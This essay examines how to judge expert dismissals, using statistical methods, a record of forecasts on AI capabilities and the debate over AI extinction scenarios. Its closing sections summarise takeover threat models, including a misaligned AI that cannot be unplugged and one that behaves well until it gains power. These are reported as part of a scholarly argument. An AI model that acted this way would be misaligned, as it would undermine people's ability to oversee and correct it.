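Any of the 40 reports could have arrived last. Its route would then have been new to the committee only if no other report named it, which is true of 12 of the 40. The chance that the forty-first report names a new route should therefore be about 12 in 40, or slightly less, because the committee has one more report to compare it with. If every route had been named in at least two reports, the estimate would be zero.

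This requires the reports to be independent draws from the same unchanging pool. Experts who copy each other repeat answers, which makes the list look more complete than it is. If the War Office had polled its rocket specialists in early 1943, most would presumably have named cordite, and the estimate would have been close to zero despite Lubbock's work on liquid fuel. A burglar who has read the committee's list also breaks the assumption, because they deliberately look for something that isn't on it.

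The committee also has to sort the reports consistently. If it counts "drill through the door" and "drill through the wall" as different routes, more routes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Even with perfect sorting, 40 reports allow only a rough estimate. The statistician Herbert Robbins proved in 1968 that the typical error of this kind of estimate is less than 1/√40, or about 16 percentage points. That limit is reassuring mainly when there are many more than 40 reports, because it shrinks as the number of reports grows.

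The 30% is the chance that the next report brings a new suggestion, and most new suggestions may be useless. If one in twenty would work, the chance that the next report brings a new suggestion that works is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%.

### When nobody has found an alternative

Often there are no reports to count, only a long search that found nothing. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that failing to find alternatives to a scientific theory can support it. If scientists have looked hard for rival theories and found none, there are probably fewer to find, and the fewer there are, the more likely the existing theory is to agree with future observations. Many particle physicists had trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, since the 1980s, largely because nobody had found another explanation that fitted the data. Experimenters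 detected the Higgs particle in 2012.

Dellsén's point that a failed search counts only if it would probably have succeeded is part of this argument. Dawid and colleagues add the difficulty of the problem as a separate unknown. Their proof requires the following:

- The failed search bears on the theory only through the number of rivals.
- The difficulty of the problem is unrelated to the number of rivals.
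- Extra rivals never make a search more likely to fail, and extra difficulty never makes it more likely to succeed.
- Extra rivals never make it more likely that scientists already have an adequate theory.
- The number of rivals is uncertain, and for at least some of the numbers in play it affects both the search and the theory's chances.

They also cover the case in which there might be infinitely many rivals, so long as nobody is certain that there are.

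The argument carries over to inventions if working routes take the place of rival theories, and "it cannot be done" takes the place of the theory. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that no route works and a 50% chance that several do. If several do, a search misses them all 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. After a search has failed:

| Chance beforehand that the problem is hard | Chance afterwards that no route works | Chance afterwards that the problem is hard |
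|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 16% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 55% | 94% |

The failure always makes it more likely that no route works, as the theorem requires, but in the bottom row the increase is only five points. Dawid and colleagues admit that this is a serious limit, because a failed search may support "this is too hard for us" more than it supports the theory. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) extends the proof to deal with the assumption that difficulty and the number of rivals are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful for inventions, since a problem may be hard precisely because few routes work.

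Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating how many rivals a theory is likely to have by looking at similar theories from the same research programme. If most of them later passed their tests, scientists in that field have probably not been choosing at random from many possibilities. The comparable evidence for a denial is how often the field's earlier denials turned out to be right.

Philosophers disagree about how much the argument achieves. Tushar Menon, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), argued that it has a significant effect only with implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary values are plausible in a successful research field. Philippe van Basshuysen (2015), in a reply subtitled *An Empiricist Note*, objected that the proof can persuade only people who already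 accept that a theory can gain support without observations of the things it describes. That objection matters less for inventions, where hardly anyone doubts that we learn something from a thorough search. Dawid's reply mostly helps experts in fields with a good record, and is of little use to someone judging the first denial in a new field.

### What "something else" predicts

There is a deeper objection to giving the catch-all a probability. Let H be all the listed explanations together, C the catch-all, and E some new evidence. By Bayes's rule,

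P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | C) P(C)]

To use this, we need P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if the truth is something nobody has thought of. But "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular, so it seems to have no definite likelihood. *How Many Alternatives?* objects more broadly that standard methods assume a complete list of outcomes, which people making real predictions and diagnoses often don't have.

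The unknown likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, and this sometimes limits the catch-all's probability to a usefully narrow range. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10%. If the listed explanations gave the evidence a 90% chance, the catch-all ends up between 0 and 11%. If they gave it only a 2% chance, the catch-all could end up anywhere between 0 and 85%. The missing likelihood therefore matters little until the listed explanations start to predict events poorly. Repeated surprises are a reason to stop refining those explanations and look for new ones.

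The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed avoiding the problem by comparing only the explanations people have put forward. Dividing the probability of one by that of another removes the catch-all from the calculation. This is enough for a scientist choosing which of two theories to work on, but someone deciding whether to rely on a denial needs to know how likely it is that both theories are wrong.

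The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), asked how people should revise their probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. In their theory, the old possibilities lose probability to the new one, but the ratios between them don't change. If three routes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a newly discovered fourth gets 20%, the first three fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The rule does not determine how much the new route should get. In later work, Karni and Vierø also allowed for people who know that they may be unaware of something and take this into account before they discover what it is.

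The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner entering his best friend's house when she had said she was working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for him. The affair should now seem less likely compared with the possibility that the two are just good friends, because the party would explain the evidence that had pointed to an affair.

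Cherwell's doubts about the V-2 are a similar case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave "a hoax" 80% and "a rocket" 20% because he assumed that any rocket would weigh sixty tons. When he learned that a liquid-fuel rocket could weigh twelve tons, he should have lowered his four-to-one odds on a hoax, because the new design was a kind of rocket and removed his main reason for suspecting a hoax.

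In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson point out that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. Someone who cannot list the unknown possibilities can still notice that plans of a certain kind usually run into some. This gives the catch-all a probability based on experience, though it doesn't supply the missing likelihood. It also requires a record of similar situations, which raises the problem of choosing a comparison class.

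### Which method to use

A record of past outcomes, where one exists, is usually better than any of these methods. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. That figure already includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed, so an estimate that starts from it needs no separate catch-all. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain they had solved the problems they met during construction, but the dam collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time.

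Without such a record, the choice of method depends on what the expert has offered. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* suits an explicit argument that ends in a very small or very large probability. Good–Turing suits a large collection of independent suggestions, but is misleading for a panel of colleagues who have talked to each other. The no-alternatives argument suits a long, well-funded search by people who wanted to succeed. When an expert has only thought for a minute and found nothing, none of these methods adds much, and the base rate for similar proposals is the best guide.

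These rough numbers are hard to avoid. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that there is no alternative to rough expert judgements when doing nothing is also a choice. It helps to write down where each number came from, partly to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the 5% chance that an argument is unsound already includes the chance of an overlooked route, adding another 5% for "unknown routes" makes the danger look almost twice as large as the evidence supports.

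## How dismissals of AI capabilities have fared

Since 2022, researchers have been asking experts for the probability of AI events by specific dates and checking the answers afterwards, so a record of outcomes is beginning to build up. The first large batch came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually not limited to one specialty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' answers with what happened for the first 38 of the 172 questions.

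### The 2022 tournament

Four of the questions concerned how well AI systems would do on tests. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
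| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had nothing to do with each other, the superforecasters would have given all of them together a probability of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. That exaggerates the failure, because a single cause, the rapid improvement of language models, lay behind all four. Someone who misjudged it once would misjudge it four times, so the table shows one large surprise more than four separate ones.

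The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but not necessarily because they knew more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

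Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual in either group. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule did well on those questions, but it would have done very badly on AI test scores.

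The researchers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger to trust. They found no link between how well people forecast the short-term questions and how worried they were about catastrophe by 2100. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance has lost some authority on AI and mathematics, but this does not show that the same person is wrong about the risk of extinction.

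### A mathematical problem as a test

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that the institute started in 2025. The panel, called LEAP, surveys 339 experts every month. One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one when the experts were surveyed. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but for 2040 a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

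On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, produced by an unreleased AI system. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had inferred from the conjecture's age that a proof was probably not close. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had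 checked the proof.

The exact question makes it less clear that the experts' 20% forecast for 2030 was far too low. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore required a solution published by the end of 2025. The 10% forecast for 2027 will turn out to have been too high, even though AI has solved two of the problems with a year to spare.

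Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed the rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For 2030, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' 20.5%. Mayland thought that the fine print might explain the low figures. The institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far. If an expert gave it an even chance of finishing its checks by 2030, a forecast of 20% would imply

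0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

for the chance that AI would find a solution in time. Another expert might have expected no delay and meant exactly 20%. Nobody can tell from the median how much of the doubt was about AI and how much about a committee.

Other forecasts do not have this problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the expected date on the public forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't update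 their old forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Still, a forecaster whose date keeps moving in one direction has reason to move it further before more news arrives.

The people who built the system were surprised too. OpenAI had it attempt all six open Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

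### What the mathematicians' doubts rested on

The LEAP experts had to write down their reasons, so we can see where the doubters went wrong. One, a mathematician, thought current AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Several thought solving a Millennium problem would require entirely new kinds of AI system. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's solution, that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

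The mathematician may well have been right about the systems of 2025. But the claim that the same kind of system would still fail after several years of improvement needed a separate argument, and the doubters mostly pointed to how hard the problems were. Murphy and colleagues record that the more hopeful experts expected ordinary improvements in language models to be enough, especially in combination with proof checkers such as Lean and with human collaborators. The Riemann proof came about in roughly that way. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI mainly added scale. The Pioneer reports that up to 10,000 copies of the system worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

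Even after the Riemann proof, the narrower claim that AI would not prove the hypothesis without an expert's help could still be right. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the right approach, and in an earlier attempt reported by Anthropic, Claude found a new partial result but not a proof. For most purposes the need for help would matter little, since experts are available.

### Five-year forecasts that lasted a few weeks

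The LEAP experts underestimated progress in programming as well as mathematics. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

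A reader of that report pointed out that the test behind this apparent five-year error had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. An expert who expected steady progress was relying on a measure that rises almost seven percentage points with each very hard problem solved.

The same thing happened with a more reliable measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey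 was still open. By then the experts and superforecasters were already rating AI's likely effect on society by 2040 higher than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters, who had started lower, raised their ratings more.

A low score can also give forecasters no indication of how fast models will improve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, as ARC Prize verified. In March, forecasters had no trend to extend and knew only that the models couldn't yet solve the puzzles.

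Where there is a trend, extending it has often predicted AI capabilities better than reasoning about what machines are like. The professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political events. He says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that this was probably true at the time. But he had also suspected that language models were the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He withdrew that argument once they were solving open problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026),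 people who simply extended the lines on a graph had long predicted 2026 or 2027.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily produce. Cowen and the line-drawers were right, or as good as right. (Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual machine.)

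You can only draw a trend line for a quantity that someone has been measuring, and many dismissals of AI capabilities concern things that either happen or don't. For example, the number of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis was zero for 167 years, so a trend line through that count would have been flat.

### The perceptron theorem

The best-known technical argument against a kind of AI is a proof of the perceptron's limits. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort inputs into two classes, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what such machines could not compute.

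The standard small example is "exactly one of two inputs is on". Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The machine must satisfy four conditions:

both off, answer no: 0 ≤ t

only the first on, answer yes: a > t

only the second on, answer yes: b > t

both on, answer no: a + b ≤ t

Adding the middle two conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights satisfies all the conditions, so training cannot find one.

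One extra unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and the output unit then subtracts 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the totals are 0 for no inputs, 1 for either input alone and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for both, so the answers are all correct. Minsky and Papert knew that machines with more layers could compute such things, but nobody had a good way to train them. In their book, they wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that it was important to find out whether the judgment was right. They added that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in many-layered machines.

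Minsky and Papert's proof is still valid, but their guess about layers was wrong. They had labelled it a guess, though people who repeated the result often left that out. In 1969 they identified the gap but not the method that would fill it. That method was backpropagation, which works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The mathematics existed by 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, in an unpublished Harvard thesis that a reader in 1975 could have found with some luck. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986.

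### Dreyfus and the unwritten rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked a different approach, the hand-written rules that made up most AI programs of the time. In a 1965 RAND Corporation paper and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people do not act intelligently by applying rules to lists of facts. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener knows from the situation what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus thought no programmer could write this know-how down as rules, because each rule would need further rules about when to apply it.

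Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. From 1984 the Cyc project spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, and the result never came close to ordinary human understanding. But he mistook a limit on what programmers could spell out for a limit on computers. Language models learn from examples instead, so their makers don't have to know the rules. Rosenblatt's perceptron had already learned from examples before Dreyfus wrote, though nobody knew how to make the method work on a problem as large as common-sense understanding. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus took neural networks seriously but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had something like human bodies and needs.

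Chess went wrong for him in another way. He thought that a computer could not play well by searching through possible moves, because their number grows too fast. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking seven moves ahead means 35⁷, or 64 billion, positions. In 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, it examined about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes that is

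200 million × 180 = 36 billion

which is not quite enough for seven moves. But a program that has found one good reply to a bad move needn't examine the others. In the best case this shortcut reduces 35ⁿ positions to about 35 to the power n/2, so the same effort reaches nearly fourteen moves. Programmers knew of the shortcut by the end of the 1950s, and Claude Shannon had described chess by search in 1950. Dreyfus had the right formula for the growth. He misjudged how much of the tree a program could skip and how fast computers would become. (He lost a game to an MIT program in 1967.)

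### LeCun and the object on the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the most eminent recent skeptic about language models. In a January 2022 interview, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said there were things they would never learn from text, such as that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He argued that no text explains this because everybody knows it, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

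Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. The interview itself had put the answer into print, which could explain this, but they also handled variations on the question. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone had written the fact down, but text can still contain the information. People write about cups that spill when someone bumps a table, and about luggage that travels with the train, and a model that gets good at predicting such sentences learns what they have in common. This didn't require a new method. The models that succeeded were larger and better-trained versions of the ones he was talking about, and OpenAI researchers had published measurements in 2020 showing that such models improved steadily with size and data.

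LeCun's second argument is about errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand, this is 37% for a thousand tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. Long answers should therefore be hopeless. The formula holds if errors are independent and if nobody ever repairs one. Neither is true of a model that rereads its work, and still less of one that has a program to check it. Suppose that each line of the Riemann proof had an independent one in a million chance of being wrong. All 17 million lines would be right with probability

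0.999999^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷ ≈ 0.00000004

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The proof exists because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can then try another. This remedy predates LeCun's argument by decades. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and in 2021 OpenAI researchers were training models to check other models' mathematics.

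LeCun's broader claim, that a system trained only on text will not reach human-level intelligence, is still open. It may never be properly tested, because today's leading models also learn from images and from practice on problems with checkable answers. He could be right about text-only training even if developers reach human-level intelligence another way, much as Rutherford was right about proton beams.

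For all three obstacles, somebody had at least outlined a remedy before it worked, which should encourage an outsider who wants to examine a dismissal. But these are famous arguments, picked because later events tested them, and an outlined remedy is weak evidence by itself. Herbert Simon and the people who built Cyc also had methods, and those methods did not achieve what they expected.

### Machines that were twenty years away

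Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not by 1985, and they still can't. He and Allen Newell had earlier predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess took four times as long as they predicted. Their programs had proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and they expected the same methods to work on larger problems, but the number of possibilities to search grew much faster than they anticipated. Dreyfus compared this kind of reasoning to a man climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the Moon.

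In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped revive the field, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Programs became good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and a program that does well on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's. Regulators and insurers also want a person to take responsibility. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

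Promises about driverless cars were similar. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, cars without a human driver provided an estimated 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year:

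end of 2027: 0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%

end of 2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

The median LEAP expert expected 7.3% by 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies still have to build the cars and get permission city by city.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, counted five as settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses included Hinton's prediction and one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By its own account, the site picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't fairly measure optimists' accuracy, just as a list of famous blunders doesn't fairly measure skeptics'.

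### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected a lot

A better sample of optimists comes from AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Early in 2025, 421 of its readers and followers forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI, an AI research group, compared the results. Most respondents had at most a few years of experience in the field. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

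| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
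| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one, and too low on two, with the largest underestimate on the security test. A group that critics might have dismissed as enthusiasts therefore forecast test scores well and did not overestimate them overall. But they had an easier task than the tournament's forecasters, because they were predicting one year ahead instead of three and had the latest scores.

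The respondents did worse on matters outside the laboratory, overestimating some and underestimating others. They expected public concern to grow roughly seven to nine times as much as it did, depending on which months are used as the starting point. They expected only about half of the companies' actual revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, which means it grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. They rightly thought OpenAI was likely to raise its risk ratings of its own models for cybersecurity and autonomy, but gave only a 30% chance to the increase that occurred for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

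Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no better at these short-term forecasts than those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term view was right.

### From test scores to effects

Since 2022, confident doubts that AI would do well on tests have mostly proved wrong, often within a year or two. The predictions that overestimated AI were mainly about jobs, cars and public opinion. One reason may be that a computer can check test answers, so a model can practise on such problems millions of times and learn from each result, whereas a mistake on a road or in a hospital can do serious harm, and the feedback may take years. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that its methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams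 thinks this is possible, but also thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The line between tests and effects is not firm. Revenue is an effect, and even the enthusiasts underestimated it. Mathematical results can also have direct effects. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They withheld the details, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Nobody has been harmed so far, but each company decided to move its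 own systems to the newer standards sooner, by the first half of 2027.

How much weight to give a dismissal therefore depends on whether the expert denies that AI could pass a test of the ability or that passing would make much difference in practice. The record gives little support to the first kind of denial when the test has checkable answers and scores are already rising. It is much less informative about the second, because few people have made precise forecasts of practical effects, and some of those forecasts were too high while others were too low. An expert who was wrong about test scores may still know a great deal about the places where AI would be used, such as hospitals.

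## When skeptics ask for a concrete account of how AI could cause catastrophe

In September 2026 a long-running argument among AI researchers reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger did not explain in his post how AI would kill everyone. Some experts think nobody has explained this convincingly, and they treat that as a reason to dismiss the danger.

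### The step from superintelligence to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, has complained for years that AI catastrophe scenarios are too vague. Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, quotes him as not much concerned about extinction for now, "because the scenarios are not that concrete". After Coxon's resignation, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, granted for the sake of argument that machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged. He argued that someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human, and said he had never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He called Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far but found it unconvincing. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on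 law and national security, also lists as an open question whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Some people who study these risks agree that the accounts are too vague. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a lack of step-by-step accounts and sketches some for six kinds of risk, without giving them probabilities. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula to show why vagueness matters:

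risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage what is exposed. For extinction, the exposure is everyone. But "AI" does not name a particular event, so the hazard and the vulnerability are hard to estimate.

Marcus has been more cautious than his headlines suggest. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)* (researchers' half-joking term for the probability that AI destroys humanity), he could not construct a realistic scenario of literal extinction. But he added that "poverty-of-the-imagination arguments" have a poor record, citing aircraft and nuclear weapons. He found it much easier to imagine a catastrophe that killed 1% of the world's people, or about 80 million. In one of his examples, criminals who have bet on a fall in share prices use AI to shut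 down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war.

So a skeptic has supplied a concrete path to catastrophe, and it doesn't require superintelligence. The complaint that scenarios are missing is much stronger against claims of extinction, so it is worth asking whether the expert means catastrophe or extinction.

### What would have to happen first

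In Noema magazine in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers tried to describe what extinction by a rogue AI would require. One species can wipe out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. The researchers argued that AI does none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. Before it could do without us, mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres would all have to run without people. Automating them would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

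This argument is useful because an outsider can check its conditions. But it assumes that the AI, or whoever is using it, wants the AI to survive, which a doomsday cult might not. The three ways of causing extinction also come from past cases, so the list has the same weakness as Newcomb's list of flying machines. Richards and colleagues themselves mention that plants helped cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, so a species can do enormous damage without competing with its victims or being clever.

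Skeptics also argue that if AI researchers really found extinction plausible, they would want to stop all AI research, and most don't. But Hubinger gives extinction more than a 10% chance and still works at Anthropic. He may be acting inconsistently, or he may think he can do more good inside the company, but his staying doesn't show that he secretly thinks the risk is remote.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has to change the world. They argue that organisations adopt technology slowly, and that a system has to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A machine that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would already have failed at many smaller jobs. This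 is a good answer to the fear of a powerful but literal-minded machine. It works less well against a company that skips the trials to get ahead of its rivals, or against a machine that behaves properly until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the latter as an engineering problem.

In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates of extinction risk tend to shrink when people examine a particular route closely, as with climate change, and that the highest estimates belong to the dangers that are hardest to examine. If people replace every refuted route with a vaguer one, no amount of checking can lower the estimate. This is a fair criticism of people who argue this way, but it can't show that the remaining danger is small, because a real danger that was hard to study would also be left over.

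### RAND looks at three routes

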